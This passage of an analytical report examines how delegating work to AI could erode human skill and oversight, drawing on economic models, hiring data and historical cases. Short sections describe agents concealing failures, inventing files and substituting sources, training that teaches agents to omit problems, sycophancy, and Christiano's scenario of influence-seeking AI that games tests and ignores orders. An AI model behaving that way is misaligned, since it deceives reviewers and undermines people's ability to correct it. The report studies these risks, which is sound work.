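κ·p(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)²],

where κ sets how quickly the person responds to results. The square brackets contain the person's loss minus the AI's. If the AI does better, the difference is positive and delegation grows. If the person does better, delegation shrinks.

### When an employer fixes the share

If an employer fixes p, skill settles where learning and forgetting cancel out:

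θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δ·p).

With Δ = 2 and half the work delegated, skill settles at 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3, whether the translator began as a novice or an expert. If the employer delegates only a tenth of the work, it settles at about 0.82. Delegation reduces skill in this case, but the lost skill does not lead to more delegation, and an employer who regretted the loss could reverse it by lowering p.

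### When the person chooses the share

If people adjust p according to results, there are two stable outcomes. They end with either full skill and no delegation, or no skill and full delegation. Between these lies a single point at which everything balances. The person is exactly as good as the AI, so they have no reason to delegate more or less, and they learn exactly as fast as they forget. This happens at

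θ = θa and p = (1 − θa) / (1 − θa + Δ·θa).

With Δ = 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, the point lies at skill 0.5 and delegation 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33. It is a saddle point, so most small changes in skill or delegation move the person away from it permanently.

Suppose two translators both have skill 0.5, the same as the AI. One delegates 30% of her work. Her learning term is 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35 and her forgetting term is 2 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.30, so her skill rises. She starts to outperform the AI, delegates less and improves further. The other delegates 36%, which makes his learning term 0.32 and his forgetting term 0.36. His skill falls, the AI starts to outperform him and he delegates more. In the long run, she does all her own work expertly and he can do none of his, although they began with equal skill and delegation rates only six percentage points apart.

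A curve through the saddle point separates the starting positions that lead to each outcome. It slopes upward, so a beginner can delegate much less than an expert before losing the skill. Even a very skilled person loses the skill if they start by delegating almost everything.

### Better AI and a larger low-skill region

If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the saddle point moves to skill 0.8 and delegation 0.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.11. The translator who delegated 30% and kept her skill would now lose it. The AI outperforms her from the start, with a loss of 0.04 against her 0.25, so she delegates more before she has practiced enough to overtake it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that improving the AI never shrinks the low-skill region, and that a good enough AI would put anyone in it who delegates at all and has less than perfect skill.

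The results may look good before the skill is lost. Suppose someone starts with skill 0.4, delegates 30% of the work and uses an AI of skill 0.5. Their average loss is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.327, compared with 0.36 if they worked alone. Their skill even rises to about 0.43 at first, because they still do most of the tasks. But they also delegate more over time, and eventually their skill falls towards zero.

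An identical person without AI would keep learning and catch up with the AI after about 0.74 units of the model's time. From then on, the person using AI does worse than they would have without it. If the AI's skill were 0.8, catching up would take about 5.1 units, roughly seven times as long. Using a better AI can therefore look like an improvement for much longer, and an employer who compared results during that period would probably encourage more delegation.

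These long-run losses depend on the assumption that people who practise enough eventually overtake the AI. If the AI is already as good as the work allows (θa = 1), nobody can overtake it, and everyone who delegates at all ends with no skill. The quality of the work doesn't fall in that case, and even with an AI of skill 0.95, the loss at full delegation is only 0.0025. But people lose the ability to do the work themselves, and perhaps to notice if the AI started doing it badly.

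### Who marks the work?

Huang and Vishnoi assume that an outside evaluator, such as a teacher or a benchmark, marks every task against a fixed standard, so the translator always learns how well she and the AI did. Someone at the top of a delegation chain usually has no such evaluator. They have to judge the AI's work themselves, and they may overrate it because they miss some of its faults.

In one variant of the model, people respond to their estimate of the AI's skill, and overestimating it enlarges the low-skill region. Suppose the AI's true skill is 0.6, so its loss is 0.16 and the saddle point is at delegation 0.25. If the translator notices only a quarter of that loss, the AI appears to have a loss of 0.04 and therefore a skill of 0.8. The saddle point then moves to skill 0.8 and delegation 0.11. The misjudgement is constant in this variant, but a real approver would probably miss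 more as their skill fell, which would strengthen the spiral. An approver who became unsure of their own judgement might instead trust the AI less, which would protect their skill.

The model also has no separate skill of reviewing. θ measures how well people do a task, and a delegated task normally gives them no practice at all. Huang and Vishnoi try a variant in which people learn by studying the AI's output. The low-skill outcome then settles at

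θ = β·θa / (β + Δ),

where β is the strength of this learning. With β = 1, Δ = 2 and θa = 0.8, that is about 0.27 instead of zero. Reading the AI's work helps, but the low-skill outcome remains.

Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted Δ or κ to data on people, so these numbers are not forecasts for a real profession. They do explain how to estimate both from records of repeated tasks, and they illustrate the calculation on an invented example. They also find the same two outcomes when they allow for several skills, an AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others, or different measures of loss, so the result does not depend on one particular formula. All these versions assume that people lose skill when they delegate and that they delegate more when the AI appears to do better, and the result depends on both assumptions.

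### Is there a critical level of AI capability?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose a similar model and claim to find a threshold. Their axioms are that learning requires some existing capability, that it requires practice, and that disuse causes forgetting. Human capability, H, changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − β·H·D,

where D is the share of work people delegate, α is the speed of learning and β (here) the speed of forgetting. Delegation changes at the rate

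γ(K − H)·D(1 − D) + δ·D²(1 − D).

People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The δ term adds social pressure, which can make people delegate because others do, even if the AI is slightly worse than they are. This model also has two stable outcomes when K is below 1.

The number ε, set at 0.01, allows people to relearn a skill they have lost entirely. With no delegation, someone with a skill level of zero improves about 25 times more slowly than someone at 0.5. Park and colleagues conclude that a society which delegated for a decade might need centuries of practice to recover, but children learn arithmetic from almost nothing in a few years because people who know it teach them. The estimate depends heavily on ε. In the paper's tests, raising ε to 0.25 cut recovery time from 77.8 to 28.0 units.

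Park and colleagues take the rate of forgetting from studies of education, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. For each, they calculate the constant rate that would produce one reported decline. A fall of 21% over 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy, for example, gives a rate of 0.02 a week. As they acknowledge, a single rate can always reproduce a single decline, so this doesn't test the equations.

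Some of these declines may come from people never learning a skill rather than forgetting it. The 17% drop in exam scores in Bastani and colleagues' experiment measures what students failed to learn. Park and colleagues treat pilots' 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of capability because they assume nearly all the pilots could once have passed.

They also fit the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation. But using the internet is very different from delegating mathematics to an AI system, and they acknowledge that the data can't establish what caused the changes in scores.

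The critical value, K* ≈ 0.85, comes from simulations of 100 people in which the AI could do 70% of tasks and was unavailable 5% of the time. Average human capability fell from 0.594 at K = 0.85 to 0.162 at K = 0.90, and K* is the point where this fall is steepest. The equations alone have no threshold at 0.85, because the high-skill outcome stays stable until K reaches 1, but chance events in the simulations push people across the boundary sooner. Changing the settings moved K* between about 0.82 and 0.92. Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis" and say that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold itself.

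They estimate K for real systems by dividing AI scores on four tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, which would mean that AI has already crossed the threshold. However, a lower estimate of its bar exam result brings the average down to 0.83, below the threshold. Test scores are also a poor guide to whether a system can take over a lawyer's or doctor's work, so the estimate does little to show when a profession is in danger.

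People might use the time they save to improve at something else. Park and colleagues tested this by giving each person two skills and a fixed amount of time. When the AI took over one skill and people spent all the time they saved on the other, their total capability rose slightly. When the AI was good at both, both skills collapsed.

### Losing the reason to check

People who can still check well may also check less because they have less reason to. Heydari separates this from the loss of skill through disuse. Each check is worth less when fewer items are faulty. If faults became ten times rarer, an employer who pays reviewers a bonus for each fault they catch would have to make the bonus ten times as large to reward the same effort. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly find that as AI becomes more reliable,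 it may become harder and more expensive for organisations to motivate people to oversee it.

Better pay or clearer responsibility may quickly restore the effort people put into checking. But someone who stops checking for long enough may also lose the skill, and higher pay would then come too late.

Heydari cites two other models from 2026. James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor model how expertise declines as organisations use AI. Wei Gu, Michael Li and Shixiang Zhu model oversight, treating the amount of checking as an outcome. Heydari describes both models briefly and does not say that either treats reviewing as a skill separate from doing the work. Shumsky and Taylor do advise employers to test whether their people can still spot errors, according to Tuck School of Business.

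Modelling the skill of judging work separately from the skill of doing it could change the conclusion, because approvers still practise judging after they stop doing the work. Nobody has tested whether that practice is enough to keep them competent, so models with a single skill may overestimate or underestimate how much lost skill leads approvers to delegate more.

### Which steps have people observed?

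| Step in the spiral | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who delegate end up with less skill of their own | Experiments show this for learners; the evidence for experienced workers is weak and disputed |
| Less skilled people rely more on AI | Some evidence, such as programmers' use of GitHub Copilot |
| People who lose skill delegate more as a result | Assumed |
| People settle at either high or low skill, with a boundary between | A result of the equations |
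| People relearn very slowly once they have lost almost all of a skill | Assumed |

Copilot is a tool that suggests code as programmers type. In work that Park and colleagues cite, programmers accepted 30% of its suggestions at first and 34% six months later, and less experienced programmers accepted more. The increase could reflect familiarity with the tool or better suggestions. The difference between experience levels shows that beginners rely on AI more, but not that losing skill led anyone to rely on it more.

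Delegation can also grow among people who have lost no skill. *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, gives the example of a professional who asks an AI system for a two-sentence reply declining a meeting. They could easily write it but prefer not to. To show that lost skill causes delegation, researchers would have to measure the same people's unaided skill and AI use repeatedly, and find that delegation rose after skill fell.

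### When approvals become training data

Approvals may also change the AI system. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired reviewers approve work without much thought, developers treat those approvals as signs of success, and training then favours whatever reviewers approve easily. This would favour confident summaries and plans that are quick to skim. Reviewers would then find less that made them stop and think, and would approve even more readily.

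Suppose an agent writes a market study based on a survey that hardly anyone answered. It can mention this in the summary or leave it out. If the agent leaves it out, a careful reviewer opens the data and rejects the study. A tired reviewer approves that study, but sends back one that mentions the problem. If developers train the agent on the tired reviewer's decisions, it learns to leave such problems out. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers want correct, properly examined work but reward approval.

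The danger depends on whether training removes faults or hides them. Suppose 1,000 items contain 50 faults, half obvious and half subtle. A reviewer who catches 95% of the obvious faults and 65% of the subtle ones will miss about 10 in total.

| Effect of training | Faults left | Reviewer's hit rate | Faults approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 obvious, 25 subtle | 80% | 10 |
| Removes the obvious faults | 25 subtle | 65% | about 9 |
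| Makes the obvious faults subtle | 50 subtle | 65% | about 18 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three cases. Their hit rate falls because the faults have become harder to see. A test with the original mixture of planted faults would still give a hit rate of 80%, so it would not detect the change.

Hidden faults would also make the skill spiral worse. An AI system that has learned to hide its mistakes seems better than it is, and people who compare its results with their own will delegate more. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, hiding mistakes has the same effect on delegation as overestimating the AI's skill.

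The evidence for this loop is also incomplete. Reviewers do become less careful, as in the Anthropic experiment where testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Mitchell and colleagues say that developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove. It is unclear how much weight developers give to quick approvals compared with software tests or ratings from other models.

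There is also evidence that people reward AI behaviour that serves them badly. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy. In another, users gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude in which their beliefs, values or actions had moved further from reality. Agents can also hide failure, for instance by inventing files or substituting one source for another without saying so. They can therefore mislead a reviewer, but this isn't evidence that careless approvals taught them to do it. Mitchell and colleagues present the complete loop as a possibility.

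Developers increasingly use feedback from AI systems instead of people. This could weaken the loop because an AI judge does not get tired, but it would also give people fewer chances to correct a model, and an AI judge also has blind spots. Gandhi and colleagues' training method, for example, used GPT-5-mini to judge whether some of the sub-agents had succeeded. If GPT-5-mini regularly missed one kind of mistake, the agents could learn to make that mistake even if every human reviewer was alert.

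## Where would the next generation of competent judges come from?

The next generation of competent judges would have to come from people starting their careers now, while AI systems are taking over much of the simple work that earlier generations trained on. A society can lose a skill even if nobody who has it gets any worse, because experts retire and too few people have learned enough to replace them. Economists have modeled how this could happen, and large American employers have been hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI. The evidence does not yet show that any profession is short of competent judges as a result.

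Suppose a country has 1,000 expert auditors. Each trains for ten years and then works as an expert for 30, so about 33 retire each year and 33 trainees replace them. Accounting firms now halve the number of trainees they take on. For ten years the number of experts stays at 1,000, because people who are already training continue to qualify. After that it falls by about 17 a year. If the firms notice the shortage in year 15, when about 917 experts remain, and immediately restore every training place, the number still falls until year 25, when it reaches about 750, even though no auditor has lost any skill.

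### How novices pay for their training

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) gives the example of an investment bank. Junior staff fill in financial models and check documents, while senior staff decide which model to use and notice oddities that the standard checks miss. Much of this judgement is tacit, meaning that people can't fully write it down, so juniors learn it by working alongside someone who has it.

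Most novices can't pay for this training because they have few savings and a bank will not lend against a skill it can't verify or repossess. Instead, they do routine work for long hours or low wages in return for the chance to work near a good teacher.

The employer takes a risk too, because a rival may hire the novice once they are trained. Ide cites a study of a large American company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other firms were also more likely to hire them away. In a model by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, experts respond to this risk by passing on their knowledge gradually, so that the novice has a reason to stay.

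Experts train novices in exchange for routine work. If an AI system does that work better or more cheaply, novices have less to offer in return. Someone else can pay for the training, as the US Medicare programme partly does for hospital doctors, but most professions have no such arrangement.

### Fewer places with the best teachers

In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert's project needs N units of routine work. Machines can do I of them, and each novice does one, so the expert hires N − I novices. A novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they work for. Wages cannot fall below zero, so the best experts cannot charge for the training and have more applicants than places.

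Each working expert trains more than one novice, so the skills of the best experts spread and the weakest experts drop out. In the long run, output is multiplied each period by

(N − I)^θ,

where θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptional experts are more common.

Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. Each working expert trains 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30% per period. Machines twice as productive as novices then take over another 0.5 units of the work. Output immediately rises to 68% above what it would otherwise have been, but each expert now trains only 1.2 novices, and growth falls to about 10% per period. After three periods the gain is gone, and after four, output is 16% lower than it would have been without the new machines. Ide's discount rate suggests that a period lasts about ten years, so the technology would look like a success for most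 of a career.

Every novice still has a job in this example. The harm comes when some novices lose their places with the best experts, learn from weaker ones and later pass on what they learned. The best experts have no reason to prevent this, because they could not have charged the novices for the full value of the training.

Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts enough supervision time to run more projects and train more novices than before. Automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm, and a technology that creates new work for novices speeds up learning. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the harmful case better, but chose the numbers above to illustrate the model rather than estimating them from any profession. In the example, skills also spread more slowly but don't disappear. Some novices would get no training only if experts needed fewer novices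 than there are.

### Knowledge that people share as a by-product

A programmer who tracks down an unusual bug mainly wants her own program to work. If she posts an explanation online, many other programmers benefit, but she gains little. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model what happens when AI makes this kind of effort less worthwhile.

They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People gain both through the same effort. They assume that knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge, and that AI supplies only advice about the case. Someone with good AI advice therefore has less reason to study, which is sensible for them but adds less to what everyone knows. General knowledge also goes out of date. In simplified notation, its precision,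 X, changes from one period to the next according to

next X = 1 / [s + 1/(X + E)],

where E is what people's learning adds and s is how quickly the world changes.

With s = 0.1 and X = 5, learning has to add 5 each period to keep X constant. If AI halves that contribution to 2.5, X falls to about 4.3 in the next period and would settle near 3.9 if people didn't cut their effort further. But they do, because learning about your own case is less useful when you understand less about the subject in general.

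Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Below that threshold, general knowledge settles at a lower level. Above it, knowledge can fall to zero if it starts low enough, and it falls to zero from any starting point once AI advice is accurate enough. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in this model.

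*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure this elasticity. It is probably well below 4 in a profession like medicine, where people must train for years before practising. The critique also questions the assumption that AI will remain unable to create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues try a version of their model in which AI does create some, and find that general knowledge can still decline, but not to zero.

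In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each generation chooses its effort once and then leaves the model, so no older expert teaches a younger one. This is a large omission for the supply of judges, because much of their training is such teaching. Robbins thinks including overlapping generations would change the results on collapse.

Some evidence supports the first step in the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that people became less active on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, because they turned to AI. Other research found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These studies show that people are sharing less, but they don't show a collapse in what people know.

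### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on entry-level work. It uses records from the American payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025.

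Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the data show no widespread job losses. The gap among young workers came from employers hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. This is roughly what we would expect if employers still needed experts but had less use for novices.

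Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for caution. Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Once they adjust for this, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations falls from 18 percentage points to 9, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs also boomed in early 2020 and had been falling relative to the least exposed since the middle of that year, long before ChatGPT. (By late 2022 it was back at its pre-pandemic level, however, and it has since fallen about 17 points further.)

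Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in national data from the American Community Survey, an estimate compatible with no gap. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms, so some young people may have found similar work at small ones. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

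Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation looks weak because adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates changes the estimate by only a tenth of a point.

### Is remote work to blame?

Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't easily supervise or teach. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they took remote work into account.

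Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to their payroll data, and the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. Neither analysis can establish what caused the fall in hiring. The two possible causes, remote work and AI, may be connected, since firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt AI later.

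A training place lost to remote work reduces the supply of future judges as much as one lost to AI, but the cause affects what happens next. If the cause is remote work, employers could reverse much of the damage by bringing people back to the office, but if it is AI, more places will probably be lost as the systems improve.

### What employment figures can't show about skill

Payroll records show who has a job, but not what they learn. A firm might hire as many juniors as ever but have them pass along drafts written by AI systems, in which case they may never learn to judge that work themselves. Another firm might hire half as many and train them much better.

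The records also don't show where the missing juniors went. In Ide's model, the damage comes from novices ending up with weaker teachers, but Ide has only anecdotes to suggest that AI causes this, such as reports of graduates joining smaller firms that once struggled to attract them. The evidence that a first job matters is better. Economists who finished their studies when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards.

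The fact that experienced workers are doing well isn't reassuring either. Someone a firm did not hire at 22 in 2023 would be only 25 or 26 today. Few employers would have trusted them with difficult judgements yet, so employers would not notice their absence until the 2030s.

### What happened when surgeons stopped needing help

Surgery has already had a version of this problem. Matthew Beane described it in *Shadow Learning* (2019), after two years of observing operations and interviewing staff at leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so trainees do real work early on and take over more of the operation as they improve. In robotic surgery, the surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console, which left trainees with much less to do, and the approved way of training them largely stopped working.

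A minority of trainees became competent anyway. They specialised in robotic surgery unusually early, rehearsed away from the operating theatre, and took on operations near the limit of their ability with little supervision. They improvised this redesign of junior training themselves, often against the rules. It probably worked best for the most determined, and practising with little supervision is an unattractive way to train surgeons.

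The hospitals had not decided to train fewer surgeons, and the trainees still had their posts, so a count of jobs would not have shown the problem.

### Fogbank and the weapons designers

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Airbnb's chief technology officer, argues in VentureBeat that past societies lost knowledge through outside shocks such as plague or conquest, while AI could cause the same loss through a thousand sensible business decisions. But the American nuclear weapons programme had already lost knowledge without such a shock.

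Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and then stopped. When the government needed more to refurbish the warheads, it no longer knew how to make the material. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, the weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problem added about $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment programme and delayed it by about a year.

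Better records would not have been enough, because the original workers did not know that the material needed a certain impurity. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, later workers rebuilt the process as closely as they could, but the material still had faults. They eventually traced the faults to the missing impurity. The original ingredients had contained the substance that produced it, but a modern cleaning step removed that substance.

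The engineers had lost the ability to make Fogbank, but they could still test a batch and see that something was wrong. Without such a test, they might have put faulty material into the warheads.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined a skill much closer to judging. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who relied on computer programs to predict how a new design would explode. The programs were only approximate, so designers had to judge how far to trust a prediction. They learned to do this by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with real explosions. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so later designers could learn from experienced colleagues but not from new tests.

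MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, they could lose the skill and have to reinvent it, even if the documents and computer programs survived. This forecast is hard to check without exploding a weapon. The designers were in a similar position to someone who approves an AI system's work, because they were given a computer's answer and had to know when not to trust it.

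### Do new skills replace the old ones?

New technology also creates skills. Ide cites an estimate that 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Hardly anyone can still use a table of logarithms, but society seems no worse at judging calculations.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts that tasks and even whole skills can become unnecessary, but argues that the practice through which people learned them may still have a purpose. A doctor doesn't need to calculate every dose by hand, but does need to notice when a figure makes no medical sense. If doctors learned to notice this by doing the calculations, they now have to learn it another way.

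The electronic spreadsheet automated arithmetic that clerical staff had done by hand. According to Ide, it also created new work for junior analysts, who had to put raw data into a standard form and check complicated formulas. So novices were still useful, and checking formulas gave them practice in finding mistakes.

In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried for a class to reproduce a famous result about government debt and economic growth. He couldn't, so he obtained the original spreadsheet from the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. One formula had left out five of the 20 countries. A novice trained in the new way of working had caught a mistake that experts had missed, which supports the optimistic reply. But the result had already influenced public debate for three years, so the new skill was not a complete safeguard.

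Someone still had to choose the data and write the formulas for a spreadsheet, and experts were glad to have juniors do it. If an AI system can do that work and check it, novices have much less to offer experts in exchange for training. Novices might direct and review AI agents instead, but someone who has never done an analysis may review one poorly and so be of little help to an expert. Employers could still give novices this work as training, but each employer would pay the full cost and might then lose the trained reviewer to a rival.

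## What could happen to a civilisation's capacity to oversee its AI systems?

A civilisation could keep every formal power over its AI systems and still lose the ability to use them well. Several researchers take this danger seriously, but it is a forecast that depends on a series of steps. There is some evidence for the early steps, at least in software, while the later ones rest mostly on argument. Even if every step happened, the result could range from unnoticed mistakes to a permanent loss of control.

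### The argument in six premises

1. Competition rewards delegation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies and states that insist on close human oversight will fall behind those that give AI systems more freedom.
2. People delegate the checking too. Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, reasons that if AI systems become more sophisticated than people, only automated defences will be able to catch the ones that misbehave.
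3. Human judgement declines. In the words of Mitchell and colleagues, "oversight degrades the overseer".
4. Institutions keep the right to decide but lose the means to decide well. Open Forum's *AI's threat to "judgment capital"* describes executives, boards and doctors who still sign the decision after much of the thinking has moved elsewhere.
5. Errors and drift go uncorrected. According to *What failure looks like*, there may be no clear moment at which people agree that something has gone wrong.
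6. Reversal becomes too costly. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said that people might have nobody else to delegate to, and that the AI systems might be able to stop them from changing course.

If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is about 26% (0.8⁶). But people could also lose oversight partially or in some other way, so doubts about one premise don't remove the danger.

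### Competition, automated checks and decline

Competition seems to encourage delegation. At the software company described earlier, people reviewed a shrinking share of the code as managers pushed for more output. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments, because a country that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that delegates this work to AI.

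However, mistakes also make an organisation less competitive. A bank will drop human review if doing so saves $1 million a year and adds $600,000 in losses from errors. It will keep its reviewers if the courts make it compensate customers and the extra errors then cost it $1.2 million. Regulators can also require the same checks from every bank, so that none gains by skipping them. Nobody can easily impose the same checks on rival countries. Courts and customers also can't punish a fault they haven't noticed, so Premise 1 is most plausible where faults are hard to see.

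Premise 2 is already true of some work, such as monitoring Anthropic's agents. That may be an improvement, since in Anthropic's experiment the automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. But automated checking threatens oversight if nobody can tell when the checker has gone wrong.

The evidence for premise 3 is stronger for learners than for experienced workers. Kulveit and colleagues add a cause of decline, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, that can operate before AI systems are good at the work. If a student expects AI to do most tax advice by the time she qualifies, she has less reason to study tax law, and firms have less reason to train her. Open Forum also warns that a society can rely for a while on judgement that earlier generations built up, but it offers no measurements.

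The argument may hold even if human judgement does not decline. In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that AI systems would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour essentially obsolete. A profession would not forget much in that time, but reviewers as good as today's would still fall behind if the work became far harder to judge. Training and practice could prevent a decline in skill, but they would help much less with a gap caused by AI systems improving quickly.

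### How an approver can hold a veto and decide nothing

As premise 4 implies, someone can have the power to veto a decision without controlling it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A country's president, for example, has formal authority over the executive branch but controls only a few of its decisions.

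In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. If the boss learns the facts, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. Choosing blindly could land her with a disaster, while his favourite will usually do her some good. Leaving out the cost of investigating, her expected benefit is

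E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B,

where B is what her favourite project is worth to her, E is the chance that she learns the facts, e is the chance that he does, and α is the share of B that she gets, on average, from his favourite.

Suppose a minister's favourite project is worth 100 to her. Her officials know the facts 90% of the time, and the project they prefer is worth 80 to her on average. If she learns the facts in 60% of cases, she can expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 80 = 88.8. If she never learns them, she can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72. She could still reject any proposal, but she would never have a good reason to, so her officials would have all the real authority.

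The minister loses fairly little because her officials want almost what she wants. If their preferred project were worth only 20 to her, she could expect just 18 when uninformed. Once she no longer understands the projects, the outcome depends heavily on how well her officials' aims match her own. The model assumes she knows this, but a minister who can't judge the projects would have trouble finding out.

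A sensible boss may also let her own knowledge decline. Learning the facts gains her (1 − α·e)·B, which is 28 in this example. If an AI system replaces the officials, knows the facts 99% of the time and proposes projects worth 95 to her on average, learning them herself gains her only about 6. She will then spend less time informing herself, which is the right choice as long as the figure of 95 is accurate.

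In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss's ignorance has an advantage, because subordinates take more initiative if they expect her to accept their proposals. This benefit may not apply to AI systems, since it isn't obvious that developers have to leave them unsupervised to get their best work. Other causes of lost control in the model do apply, such as having too many subordinates to supervise or too little time before a decision.

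A boss's veto keeps some force when her subordinate can supply evidence that she is able to check. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the projects would be worse for the boss than doing nothing. She can then refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate proves that it isn't that project. Someone approving an AI system's work could likewise use a veto to demand a Lean proof. The veto would be much less useful if the system could offer only a summary that the approver had to take on trust.

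Organisations may keep human experts in the chain merely to absorb liability, without giving them meaningful control. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this as a "moral crumple zone". Real authority may also pass to the owners of AI companies rather than to the AI systems. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, imagines people handing so many decisions to tools from the two leading AI companies that they think less critically and the companies' owners gain influence.

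### Christiano on what failure looks like

Christiano's account of how errors go uncorrected begins with the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. Police can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies for reaching a measurable goal.

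For a time, people notice when a measure has stopped tracking what they care about, and they fix it. If complaints about the police fall because officers discourage them, a city can start surveying victims. But as the systems grow more complex, finding better measures becomes too hard for people to do without help. They turn to AI systems for this too, and then need some other measure to judge those systems. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree about whether things are going well. Popular movements demand reform without knowing what to change, and countries that slow down fall behind.

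The second part of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that come to seek influence for its own sake. Training can produce such systems because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They behave well as long as that serves them, and tests for good behaviour favour whichever systems are best at appearing good. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a series of failures from which people can't recover. People could also lose control quietly. For example, military leaders might issue an order and find that it is ignored.

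People have gamed statistics before, but we only know of the cases that somebody caught, so they support the early part of this story better than the later part. Christiano also presents this story as the most likely way to fail, not the most likely outcome. In the comments under the post, he writes that his median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He later told Filan that failure to align AI might make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance of success.

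Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubts that a society could stay only partly in control for long. If people have AI systems that mostly do what they want, he expects them to use those systems immediately to build better ones and to undo harms such as manipulative social media. If they have already lost the power to do that, he expects them to lose almost all control over the future. His optimistic case requires people to recognise the harm, or to have AI systems that reliably point it out.

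### Why delegation would be hard to undo

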